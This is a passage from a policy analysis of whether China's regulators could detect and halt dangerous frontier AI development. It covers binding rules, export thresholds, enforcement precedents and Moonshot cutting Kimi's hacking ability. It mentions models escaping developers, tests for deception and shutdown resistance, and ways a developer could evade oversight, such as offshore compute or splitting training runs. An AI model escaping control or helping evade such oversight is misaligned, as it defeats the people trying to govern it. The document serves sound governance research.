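| Guidelines on agents (May 2026) | Policy of three agencies | None; sorts decisions and sectors instead | Stricter filing in sensitive sectors | Asks developers to be able to block an agent |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard that officials use for registration | None; pass marks for answers | None for dangerous capabilities | None of its own |
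| TC260's emergency guide (2025) | Guidance | None; grades incidents | Not binding | None |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Guidance | Intelligence counts toward a grade | Not binding | None |
| Draft standard on AI applications | Draft | Abilities count toward a level | None in force | None |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework (2025) | Voluntary | Yes, yellow and red lines | Voluntary | Developers restrict themselves |
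| Companies' safety pledges (2024, 2025) | Voluntary | None | Voluntary | Developers decide |
| Comprehensive AI law | Not enacted | – | – | – |

The only clear capability thresholds are in a low-ranking document that no company has to adopt. The highest-ranking instruments bind companies but don't set limits on what a model can do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the numerical pass marks in GB/T 45654-2025 show that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based" safety standards. But those pass marks measure how acceptable a model's answers are. They show that Chinese regulators are willing to set numerical tests, which is encouraging, but not that they would apply one to hacking or self-replication.

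### Will the guidance become binding?

People who expect binding rules to follow can point to the labeling of AI-generated content, which went from voluntary advice to a legal requirement in about two years. In August 2023, TC260 published a non-binding practice guide on how to label such content. In September 2024, in version 1.0 of the Framework, the committee called for regulations on both visible and hidden labels. The CAC and three other agencies issued the labeling measures in March 2025, together with a mandatory national standard, and both took effect that September.

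A legal analysis on DataGuidance, a legal information service, observed that the governance measures in version 1.0 looked like a summary of potential legal requirements. Labels have since become a legal requirement. In the same document, TC260 also proposed registering systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, but this is not yet required.

The difference probably has two causes. First, the deep synthesis provisions of January 2023 already required providers to label some synthetic content, and the practice guide explained how to do it. No binding Chinese rule yet requires developers to keep a model under control, so there is no existing duty for TC260's advice on loss of control to spell out. Second, labeling costs little and helps the state trace information, whereas a limit on capabilities could deprive China of a leading model. The labeling case therefore shows that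 Chinese guidance can become binding quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the advice on loss of control will.

Officials could also use the guidance without a new rule. Wen calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising companies, although it isn't mandatory. Regulators already use the registration standard in much the same way.

However, officials who helped prepare version 3.0 describe a system that isn't ready for this. China National Radio's *What Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework Focuses On* (2026) reports that Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a CAC technical center, said China still lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. This list of gaps doesn't mention tests for deception or resistance to shutdown. Li Yangchun, from another institute that took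 part in the drafting, described a combination of company self-assessment, outside verification and official spot checks. That would be a sensible way to test for dangerous capabilities, but someone would first have to decide which ones to test for.

A skeptic would say that guidance without thresholds restrains nobody. Qinghe could follow version 3.0, grade its systems, write an emergency plan and keep a human in charge of every payment its agents make. If its next model were far better at hacking than expected, nothing in those steps would require the company to stop, and its managers would have strong commercial reasons to continue. The drafters of the registration standard also removed its only sentence about self-replication and weapons while TC260 was strengthening the Framework.

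The yearly warnings may also have a bureaucratic purpose. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written about version 2.0, argues that the CAC uses TC260's annual updates to keep its influence over AI policy. If so, the CAC would have reason to publish something impressive each September whether or not the leadership intended to act on it. But this doesn't explain why the committee wrote about deception and recursive self-improvement when it could have filled the document with more familiar risks.

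The skeptics are right about what the guidance does now, but the labeling case gives some reason to expect it to do more. The CAC could most quickly give the guidance practical effect by asking for shutdown and deception tests during registration, much as it began testing chatbots before any rule explicitly allowed it to. But Beijing would need a new rule to cover a model that Qinghe keeps for its own engineers.

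## Can the Chinese state make AI developers stop?

The Chinese state could almost certainly stop a known company from releasing a known model. It would find it harder to learn that a developer was training a dangerous model, or to assess what an unreleased model could do before an accident revealed it.

To stop a developer, officials need the legal power to give the order, knowledge of who is training what, the technical skill to judge the model, leverage over the company, and local governments that carry out the order. Strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. Officials might be able to close Qinghe, the imaginary start-up, in an afternoon, but they would have no reason to if they didn't know its new model could break into power grids.

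### Legal power

None of China's published AI rules explicitly lets officials halt a training run because of what the model might do. The Interim Measures let officials suspend a public service but exempt internal use.

But Beijing has broad national security powers, and it has used them against an AI company that had already left the country. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for more than $2 billion. According to the magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (roughly, "No Escape: China's 'AI Ban' Shakes the World"; 荣, 2026), several ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 the economic planning agency's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the deal and told the parties to undo it, and in August Manus announced it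 was independent again.

The office was policing foreign ownership, not model safety. Still, the case suggests that Beijing would find a law to cite if it wanted to stop a training run, much as Washington used export controls to get Anthropic's models withdrawn.

Beijing is also drafting new powers over AI exports. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies must already register before exporting a listed technology, although the list isn't final. The draft would restrict a large model if its training took 10^26 computing operations, it has 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. According to 荣, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max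 and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter limit, so the draft would cover models that already exist. The ministries also propose to ban exports of AI that writes and mutates malicious code.

These thresholds are much closer to a limit on dangerous capabilities than anything in the registration standard. But they apply only when technology leaves China, so Qinghe could exceed all of them at home. It could also sell foreigners access to a restricted model over the internet, which the controls don't cover, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). A foreign criminal could therefore still rent the model. The draft mainly protects China's ownership of its technology.

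### Knowing who is training what

Regulators learn a good deal about a model once its developer applies to release it. Leading developers also talk to regulators informally and regularly, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a set of scenarios from July 2026 about the first Chinese model to match Anthropic's Mythos. One contributor expects that a company with such a model would seek informal approval before releasing it, for fear of a crackdown. That is plausible for a company that knows what its model can do and plans to release it, but less reassuring about one that has not tested what its model can do or wants to keep the model to itself.

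Large training runs leave physical traces. Suppose Qinghe wanted to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, it would need about 32,000 chips. With their servers and cooling, they might draw 45 megawatts, as much as a large factory. Officials could find a site like that through its power connection.

They would then have to find out what the chips were doing. A data center that trains a frontier model looks much like one that runs a chatbot. ChinaTalk points out that foreign analysts can't tell from satellite pictures which chips a building contains or how heavily its owner uses them. Chinese officials can walk in and ask for the records, unless Qinghe rents its computing power in a country like Malaysia. Chinese developers do use data centers in Southeast Asia. Qinghe might also stay below a threshold by training smaller models separately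 and combining them.

At least one precedent is discouraging. The shopping company Pinduoduo built code into its Android app that exploited flaws in users' phones to collect data and interfere with rival apps. Hundreds of millions of people had the app, and the CAC had spent years policing how apps handle personal data. Yet independent security researchers, not the CAC, exposed the code in 2023. Outside researchers could not examine an AI model that never left its developer's servers.

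### Judging what a model can do

Technical judgment is probably the weakest part of China's capacity, but we can't be sure because officials keep so much of their testing secret. A contributor to ChinaTalk writes that the government doesn't seem to check new models for cyber or biological capabilities, and that Moonshot released Kimi K3 without visible scrutiny.

Chinese regulators have more practice at reviewing models than almost any other government. Since 2023 they have completed more than 1,200 full registrations, often after several rounds of questions and changes. According to Bit Wise, they also seem to stay in contact with providers after launch, as they do with social media platforms. They have learned how companies build models and where the companies' paperwork is unreliable. They know less about models' ability to hack or self-replicate, because they have mostly reviewed chatbots'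 answers.

The number of applications also limits how closely the CAC can examine each one. According to Bit Wise, in spring 2024 the CAC relaxed a separate review of companies sending data abroad, partly because it couldn't keep up. If the CAC also hired outside agencies to test chatbots, as some lawyers believed, then some of the testing experience lies with those agencies.

The industry ministry started building its own model safety benchmark in July 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research center under the ministry is leading the work and was recruiting companies and experts to help. The center said existing frameworks could not meet the needs of safety governance. Its benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Testers will combine automated stress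 tests with human oversight. They will also try jailbreaks, which the registration standard doesn't require, so the benchmark should better measure how easily an attacker can get past a model's refusals.

The benchmark may not measure dangerous capabilities, though. It covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the registration standard. If the center has adopted the standard's list, a model could score well and still be very good at hacking.

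Other Chinese institutes come closer to the testing that's needed. The Shanghai AI Laboratory already tests models for cyber offense and deception, and another think tank under the industry ministry has added loss of control to its benchmark. China therefore has people who can do this work, but no public body with the authority to demand an unreleased frontier model and test it for these abilities. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country among the world's AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025 as a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks, and it can't order a company to hand anything over.

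The experts also have their own interests. The Shanghai AI Laboratory both develops and tests models, and the ministry's center is asking companies to help write the benchmark that others may use to judge them. One ChinaTalk contributor worries that everyone with enough expertise to brief the government "also has a horse in the AI race". Western governments have the same problem, but Britain's AI Security Institute at least employs its own testers.

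The export draft gives some reason for optimism because it uses numbers to define what an agent can do. According to 荣, an agent may be restricted if it can split a task into a chain of at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of the subtasks. Another threshold is the ability to coordinate at least 60 agents working at once. Officials could write a limit on autonomous hacking in the same way.

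It is unclear how carefully anyone checks the numbers. On 22 October, six days after the ministries published the draft, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their export registrations. Officials may have been talking to both companies for months. If not, they had time to read the applications but probably not to test a frontier model's abilities independently.

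### Leverage over companies

Few Chinese companies could defy a direct order for long. In July 2021, the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app DiDi, days after the company listed its shares in New York against regulators' wishes. A year later, the CAC fined DiDi 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. One of ChinaTalk's scenarios assumes that AI companies would obey a strict new reporting rule because they remember what happened to DiDi and Ant.

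Officials can also act through the businesses an AI company depends on. Two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect in 2023, Apple removed ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store. An order to a cloud provider or a power company could stop a training run even if the developer refused to cooperate.

This leverage is weaker against people who don't need the Chinese market. Bit Wise suggests some companies may launch abroad first while they wait for approval at home. Manus tried to leave China altogether, and its failure probably discourages others. But although Beijing had months to undo the sale of Manus, it couldn't have undone the publication of a model's weights.

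### Local governments

An order from Beijing usually reaches a company through a provincial or city government. Local leaders have reasons to enforce it leniently, since their careers depend partly on growth and investment. Provincial offices of the CAC help decide which models pass review, and cities such as Shenzhen pay companies for successful registrations.

China's campaign against air pollution shows how local governments can undermine national policy. After 2013, those in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by underreporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. They changed their behavior only when Beijing sent its own inspectors.

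The central government could do the same for AI more easily, because China has perhaps a dozen companies that might train a frontier model, compared with many thousands of polluting factories. Most of these companies are in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai or Shenzhen, where the central government can deal with them directly. Their data centers are harder to monitor. Many are in poorer provinces with cheap power, such as Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, where local officials are keen to have large computing sites.

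### The enforcement record

*State of AI Safety in China*, a 2025 report, described enforcement by the CAC and the science ministry as "campaign-style", selective and uneven. In a campaign, officials pursue one kind of violation intensively for a few months, publish the totals and move on to another.

The CAC's own numbers fit this description. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Its targets included products released without the required registration, apps that digitally undress people in photographs, and unlabeled AI content. It said that by June it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed 960,000 pieces of content and acted against 3,700 accounts.

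Only 346 services had registered by the time the campaign began. Many of the 3,500 products were small, and some had broken other rules, but the total suggests that many AI products had reached the public without approval, and officials evidently hadn't been stopping them as they appeared.

The publicly known AI penalties are mild, and none is nearly as severe as DiDi's fine. In 2024 a district regulator in Chongqing found that an AI writing website had generated forbidden material. It warned the site and suspended its writing function for 15 days.

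Nor can anyone outside the government name a frontier model that Chinese regulators permanently rejected, because the CAC doesn't publish its refusals.

The term "campaign-style" fits enforcement after launch better than enforcement before it. Regulators approve dozens of registrations a month, and a large company can't skip registration unnoticed because its chatbot is too visible. A small app may go unnoticed until the next campaign, but this matters less for frontier AI because only a few large companies can train such models. The greater worry is that enforcement depends on political attention. Officials would have to watch for dangerous capabilities every month, even when the leadership was preoccupied with growth or a trade dispute.

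### Is the release gate already built?

In *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, independent researcher Collin Hogue-Spears makes the best case that the Chinese state can make AI developers stop. Hogue-Spears argues that Washington had to put together its controls on frontier models within a month in 2026, whereas China has had a working procedure since 2023. Companies know what evidence to submit, officials know how to review it, and a product launches only after passing the review. Baidu opened its ERNIE chatbot to the public 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect.

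Hogue-Spears argues that Beijing would need only a few additions to its existing rules to control a model as dangerous as Mythos, and that these would require new technical standards but no new legal theory. Companies would have to disclose their models' advanced cyber and autonomous abilities. They would face tighter controls whenever they retrained a model or connected it to new tools. Officials could also restrict who may use a model as a condition of registering it.

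The legal part of this argument is convincing. Officials began testing chatbots before any rule clearly required them to, and companies went along. The registration standard is also easy to extend, because it was written to support testing and filing, according to its introduction (translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research center).

But a procedure depends on the quality of its tests. If Qinghe had to disclose its model's hacking skills, someone would have to check whether it had tested honestly and tried hard enough to draw those skills out. Tighter control of updates would also be a big change, since few updates appear in the CAC's announcements, and officials would have to decide which ones justify another review.

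The additions would also govern release, and Hogue-Spears doesn't claim they would do more. Hogue-Spears finds "little evidence of a halt" in China and expects developers to keep building more capable models "inside a controlled perimeter" while the state narrows who can use them. The four named contributors to ChinaTalk's scenarios disagree more about what Beijing will choose than about what it can do. Three put the chance of a staged release, starting with ministries and trusted companies, at between 45% and 65%. The fourth thought the state would most likely keep the model for itself.

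A staged release would count as capability restraint, and China could probably carry one out. It would keep a hacking tool from criminals for a while, but it wouldn't help if the model escaped from its developer during training.

### What happened when China banned bitcoin mining

No government has yet tried to shut down frontier AI training across a whole country, but China has tried to shut down Bitcoin mining, which also runs on large computing sites. Miners use warehouses full of specialized machines to perform calculations that secure the currency, and they earn new coins in return. They need a lot of cheap electricity, and before 2021 they found it in Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Sichuan.

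On 21 May 2021 a committee of the State Council called for a crackdown on mining. Provinces acted within weeks. Sichuan told power companies to find and cut off 26 suspected mining projects by 20 June. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research center at the University of Cambridge, estimated China's share of the world's bitcoin mining before and after the ban:

| Month | China's share of computing power used for bitcoin mining |
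|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| May 2021 | 44% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

Cambridge's estimate of zero for China's share of mining was too low. Cambridge located miners by the internet addresses they used to connect to several large mining pools, and many Chinese miners disguised their addresses through foreign servers. When the share jumped back in September, Cambridge concluded that many had probably kept mining in secret.

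China still shut down most of its bitcoin mining within two months, after leading the industry for years. The computing power of the entire bitcoin network, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's address, fell by about half between May and July.

The state found it harder to keep Bitcoin mining from returning. In November 2025 Reuters reported that mining in China was recovering, and cited an estimate from Hashrate Index, an industry tracker, that China had about 14% of the world's mining. Miners were using surplus electricity in provinces that had built more power and data centers than they needed. The network had grown about sixfold since the ban, so a 14% share meant more computation than China had hosted in May 2021. Newer machines, however, use far less electricity for each calculation.

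Local officials had helped to hide some of the mining. In August 2023 a court sentenced Xiao Yi, the former Party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. He had supported a mining company that used about a tenth of the city's electricity, and had told officials to falsify statistics to hide its activities. The sentence shows how severely Beijing can punish a disobedient official. But the company had operated for about four years, so Beijing may not notice a computing site that uses a lot of electricity if local leaders want to protect it.

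Frontier AI training would be easier to suppress than cryptocurrency mining in one respect, because it needs thousands of advanced chips with fast connections between them. A miner can still earn money with ten machines in a shed. Closing the 20 largest sites would therefore hurt AI training far more than it would hurt mining.

In other ways, stopping AI developers would be harder than stopping bitcoin miners. Beijing wanted no bitcoin mining, so any mine was a violation. But it wants AI data centers, so it would have to find the one dangerous project among many legitimate ones. Beijing could also tolerate some failures in enforcing the mining ban, because a hidden mine does little harm. A single hidden AI project could defeat the purpose of a limit on models that might escape human control.

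### The tutoring crackdown

China's crackdown on private tutoring in July 2021 followed a similar course. The Party and the State Council barred tutoring companies from teaching school subjects for profit and from raising money on the stock market. By February 2022, according to the education ministry, the number of tutoring centers for school subjects had fallen 92%, from about 124,000 to 9,728. New Oriental, one of the largest companies, dismissed 60,000 people.

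Parents still wanted help with exams, so many tutors began teaching in private homes or described their lessons as something else, often charging more. In 2023 the ministry had to issue new rules on penalties for illegal tutoring.

The tutoring case is mainly evidence of Beijing's leverage over companies. Beijing destroyed most of the value of several large, popular companies within days, and they had no way to resist. The case is weak evidence about detection, because everyone knew where the tutoring centers were, and tutoring in a family's living room has little in common with running a data center. But in both crackdowns, the large, visible businesses closed quickly while some of the activity moved to places where officials had trouble detecting it.

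### What a gate at release cannot do

The registration procedure doesn't cover internal use, so no matter how many tests officials added to it, they would never learn through it about a dangerous model that Qinghe kept for its own engineers. Officials could still raid the company, but only if someone warned them.

The procedure also can't recall open weights. Anthropic could switch off Mythos 5 when Washington objected, but as SecureWorld's *Alert* points out, nobody can do that to an open model such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Beijing could punish Z.ai and order Chinese websites to delete the weights, but copies would remain around the world.

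Officials would therefore have to act before a model is published, which the new export registration may let them do. The account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", which implies that a developer now needs permission to publish a powerful new model. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), officials had been discussing new limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai since at least July. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, reports that the proposals included simple licenses for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones.

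Beijing would close one of the largest gaps in its rules if it used this power to examine what a model can do, but it hasn't clearly done so yet. The controls exempt technology that is already public, and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) shows how quickly that exemption can come to cover more. Graham Webster, writing in Tech Policy Press in August, thought Beijing had not decided how to balance openness against control.

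Finally, no regulator can stop a project that the Party leadership wants. The CAC answers to the same leaders as the military and the security services. If the Ministry of State Security asked Qinghe to build a model for breaking into foreign networks, the CAC could not block the model by refusing to register it, because the model would never be a public service. One ChinaTalk contributor points out that China built its first nuclear weapons in secret and hid factory towns in its mountains, and thinks that a frontier model would be easier to hide. The export draft already provides for such projects. It would ban companies from exporting high-performance agents made for defense, but it does not limit what those agents may do in China.

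## Has Beijing accepted slower AI progress as the price of control?

Beijing has accepted slower product launches to control what chatbots say, but no public case shows it accepting slower progress in Chinese models' capabilities. When its draft rules threatened the AI industry in 2023, it softened them within about three months.

A government can warn about AI without giving anything up, so its statements are weak evidence that it would restrain dangerous AI. A decision that leaders made despite expecting it to slow AI progress is better evidence. The Interim Measures come closest to such a decision, because officials wrote them while they feared that China was falling behind.

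### How the 2023 draft became softer

The CAC published its draft rules in April 2023, five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. They would have required developers to ensure "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all their training data and output. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) calls this standard effectively impossible to meet. Language models invent facts, and the web text they learn from is full of errors.

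The final text came out on 13 July. *Full steam ahead* (2023), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes most of the changes in this table.

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers must ensure that it is true and accurate | Developers take "effective measures" to improve it |
| Answers | Must be true and accurate | Developers take effective measures to make them more accurate and reliable |
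| A model that produces forbidden content | Developer retrains it within three months | Developer corrects it, with no fixed deadline |
| Research and internal use | No clear exemption | Exempt if the public in China can't use the service |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan | No figure, but officials can still fine companies under other laws |
| Responsibility of users | Mostly the provider's problem | Provider can assign some of it to users by contract |

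Suppose a user tricked the chatbot of Qinghe, the imaginary start-up, into praising a banned movement. Under the April draft, Qinghe would have had three months to retrain its model so that this couldn't happen again, and no developer knows how to guarantee that. Under the July text, it has to fix the problem and report it, but it can take as long as the regulator allows.

Some changes could hurt companies. The CAC gained the power to have other authorities take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules. The July text also sets no ceiling on fines, so a company may face a larger one under the data protection laws.

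The July text also added the exemption for research and internal use, which lets a dangerous model avoid review. Officials chose not to apply the rules to AI that a company uses only internally because they wanted growth, and Slaughter and May describes the exemption as a "pro-innovation carve-out". In 2023 they were probably thinking of factories and university laboratories, not of models that might escape, but they haven't narrowed the exemption in the three years since.

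### Why the government gave way

Chinese scholars held roundtables on the draft and published articles proposing specific changes. Technology companies lobbied more quietly. Baidu had the most to lose, since it had released an invitation-only version of its ERNIE chatbot a month before the draft appeared. The July text reflected many of the scholars' suggestions, according to Singer and Sheehan.

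A weak economy and American chip controls strengthened the critics' case. China's economy grew by only 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, and officials in Beijing did not yet know that Chinese companies had large stockpiles or that Nvidia would design new chips that complied with the controls. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, argued for leniency in an analysis titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

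The signatories also changed. The CAC issued the draft alone, but the economic planning agency signed the final text second, ahead of five other bodies. Singer and Sheehan read the order of signatures as a measure of influence and conclude that the planners had begun to counterbalance the CAC.

This suggests that the CAC's strictness doesn't reflect the leadership's priorities. The CAC, which was thinking mainly about content, proposed rules that would have greatly slowed AI progress, and the rest of the government refused to accept them. Any serious limit on frontier models would go through the same negotiation, with more money and military power at stake. The CAC may also have made the April draft stricter than it intended the final rules to be, to leave itself room to bargain. In that case, the draft is weak evidence of any will to restrain AI.

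But the July text still burdened the industry. Officials kept the ban on forbidden content and the security assessment before launch, even though they thought the chip controls might cripple Chinese AI. They could have suspended both requirements until the industry caught up. So the leadership will accept some commercial damage for a goal it cares about enough, as it did for political control in 2023.

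### What the delays cost

The rules hurt companies mostly by delaying them. Sheehan reports that some companies waited months for approval and that others switched from generative AI to industrial applications. No one has published a reliable estimate of how much this harmed the industry.

The delays probably got shorter. Singer and Sheehan give the number of services that registered in the first two years, which can be compared roughly with later totals from MLex and the CAC.

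| Period | Services registered | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August to December 2023 | 64 | 14 |
| 2024 | 238 | 20 |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 50 |

Officials now approve services at more than three times the 2023 rate. The number of applicants has surely grown too, so the rate doesn't measure how long a typical company waits, but the increase doesn't suggest that the government is trying to slow the industry down.

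Waiting for approval also harms AI progress less than it may seem. While the regulator reviews Qinghe's chatbot, the company's engineers can keep working on the next model, because training needs no approval. Qinghe loses revenue and the conversations with users that would help it improve. But it loses few customers to OpenAI or Google, because China keeps their chatbots out of its market. A British or Canadian start-up that waited six months for a license would lose its customers to American companies.

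The more serious loss is the companies that left generative AI, since one of them might have become another DeepSeek. But they left because of the paperwork and uncertainty, and Beijing had not identified any of them as dangerous.

### A cycle of control and growth

Singer and Sheehan argue that the softening of 2023 is part of a longer pattern. China's leaders treat technology as a source of growth and leave companies alone when they feel technologically weak, then reassert control when they feel strong. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

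| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growing by about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, little regulation |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead in some areas | Strong rebound in 2021 | Rules on algorithms and deepfakes; crackdown on technology companies |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Weak | Softer Interim Measures; delays to a general AI law |
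| Since early 2025 | Competitive again, after DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak | Uncertain |

In the second period, Chinese companies dominated world markets for facial recognition and other kinds of computer vision, so the leaders were confident that the industry could withstand strict rules. After ChatGPT came out, they realized that China had been strong in the wrong technology, and they loosened policy within months.

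Singer and Sheehan wrote in July 2025, when Chinese leaders were confident about the country's AI but the economy was weak. They said that confidence and the economy had always moved together before, which made Beijing's next step hard to predict. Their account of 2017 to 2020 doesn't quite fit that pattern, because the economy was growing fast while leaders thought China was behind in AI and regulated it very little. If that account is right, confidence has mattered more than growth, and China would be expected to have tightened control after DeepSeek's success despite the weak economy.

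On the whole, Beijing has accepted slower AI progress in exchange for control. Labeling rules took effect in September 2025, and rules on AI companions followed in 2026. Beijing undid the sale of Manus to Meta. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and in November it promised faster AI legislation. Its officials also had reason for confidence, because Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in March 2026, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026).

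This is an imperfect test of the cycle theory, because American companies had regained some of their lead by the middle of 2026. Sheehan gives Anthropic's Mythos as the example and attributes the recovery to capital and computing power. Under the theory, Beijing should then have started to relax its controls. It may not have noticed the change yet, or it may have looked at general benchmarks, where the gap was small. The theory is hard to refute because it rests on only four periods and on Beijing's confidence, which nobody can measure directly.

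What Beijing tightened matters more for the question of restraint. Almost all of the recent measures govern content, the treatment of users, or who owns Chinese technology. Singer and Sheehan report that officials in Zhejiang province screened DeepSeek's investors and told headhunters to leave its staff alone, and that some employees reportedly surrendered their passports. These severe controls keep talent and secrets in China, and officials presumably hope they will protect the pace of Chinese AI, if they affect it at all.

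The export list has the same purpose. Chinese analysts quoted by the Global Times described it as a way to stop core technologies from leaving China, and added that companies could still export restricted ones if they complied. The limits on malware and bug-finding tools are a partial exception. The drafters justified them by citing the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure and government systems, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). That concern is about what a model can do, although the proposed limits apply only to exports.

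If the cycle is real, Beijing tends to loosen its rules when it thinks China is behind. That would be a problem for Amodei's plan, which would use chip controls to keep China behind so that American companies could slow down without being overtaken. But the theory is about domestic regulation, and a government that is losing a race might still welcome an agreement that holds back the leader.

### Strict texts and lenient practice

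Angela Zhang, the legal scholar who sees the Interim Measures as a help to the industry, thinks foreigners have been misled by how strict China's AI rules look on paper. She says Beijing enforces them leniently because it wants its AI companies to grow. She also warns that this leniency could let dangers build up until there is an accident.

Much of the record supports her. Officials have written copyright and personal data requirements that they can hardly enforce, and the penalties for unregistered products have mostly been small. The Chinese state also invests in AI companies and buys their products, which gives it reasons to regulate them lightly.

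Her argument is weaker for political content. Singer and Sheehan describe specialized CAC teams that audit companies' compliance, focusing on answers to politically sensitive questions, so a company whose chatbot discusses the Tiananmen massacre can't count on leniency.

Even there, officials may have relaxed a little. Singer and Sheehan suggest this is because a chatbot talks to one person at a time, so a forbidden answer about Taiwan does little damage compared with a social media post that millions of people share. On this view, the CAC realized that chatbots threatened the Party less than it had feared, and it gave up little control in 2023 and 2024.

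So enforcement seems to depend on what the leadership fears, and a rule's wording is a poor guide to how strictly officials will enforce it. China could pass a strict law on loss of control over AI and hardly apply it. Or, if the leaders became frightened enough of dangerous capabilities, officials could press companies hard using a few vague sentences in existing rules.

### What it means that China largely caught up

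Chinese models were well behind American ones when the Interim Measures took effect, but the leading Chinese companies closed most of the gap over the next two years. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models, the best of which are Chinese, trailed the frontier by six to ten months at the start of 2025 and by four to seven months more recently.

Sheehan doesn't claim that the rules helped. He thinks policy matters much less than talent, capital and computing power, and China trains more of the top AI researchers than any other country. American officials would also cite China's use of American technology. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable and of having access to restricted Nvidia chips.

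With such strong forces pushing the other way, the rules could have slowed Chinese AI considerably without anyone being able to tell. China might have caught up by early 2024 if the CAC had not regulated its companies. Benchmarks also leave out the start-ups that read the requirements and gave up, and show only companies that continued, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which did well under the rules.

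Still, the rules probably did little to hold back the leading developers' capabilities. A model gets most of its abilities in training, where the rules set conditions on the data but don't require approval or limit how capable the model may become. Teaching a finished model to avoid forbidden topics takes some engineers and computing power, but much less than building it. Officials also enforced the rules loosely, especially on training data, where a literal reading of the standard would have ruled out much of the open web. So the three usual explanations are all partly right: the rules were a small burden, officials applied them loosely, and other factors mattered more. We can infer little about capability restraint from that small burden, though, because a rule that stopped training would have set developers back substantially.

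Beijing's will should be judged by what officials expected at the time, even though the rules turned out to do little harm. In the summer of 2023, they had heard from Baidu and from their own scholars that strict rules would hurt AI development, and they kept the core of the rules anyway. But they had also just removed the parts that the industry said would hurt most. The episode is therefore evidence that Beijing will accept moderate harm to AI development for the sake of political control. It is very little evidence about whether Beijing would accept severe harm to avoid a danger that many of its officials consider speculative.

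### Moonshot trims its model's hacking skills

The best recent example of a Chinese developer limiting a dangerous capability is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October 2026. The model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error.

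Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. To measure the effect, it tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to take control of the program within three attempts.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
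| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The figures for K3 and DeepSeek come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot ran all the tests itself.

The filtering doubled the share of tasks K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but this loss was small compared with the model's gain over its predecessor. That gain would have been about 57 points without the filtering, which removed fewer than ten of them. The model Moonshot released still completed more than twice as many of these hacking tasks as the one it had published three months earlier.

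Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, it only has to stay behind the best closed models, which keep improving. If American companies release models that are better at hacking every few months, Moonshot can release more capable models too, as long as they stay behind the American ones.

Nothing public indicates that a regulator asked for the cut. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne gives only the company's own reasons, as does China Daily, a state newspaper whose editors would probably have welcomed a chance to credit the authorities. A private request is possible, since Chinese officials hold informal, unannounced talks with leading developers.

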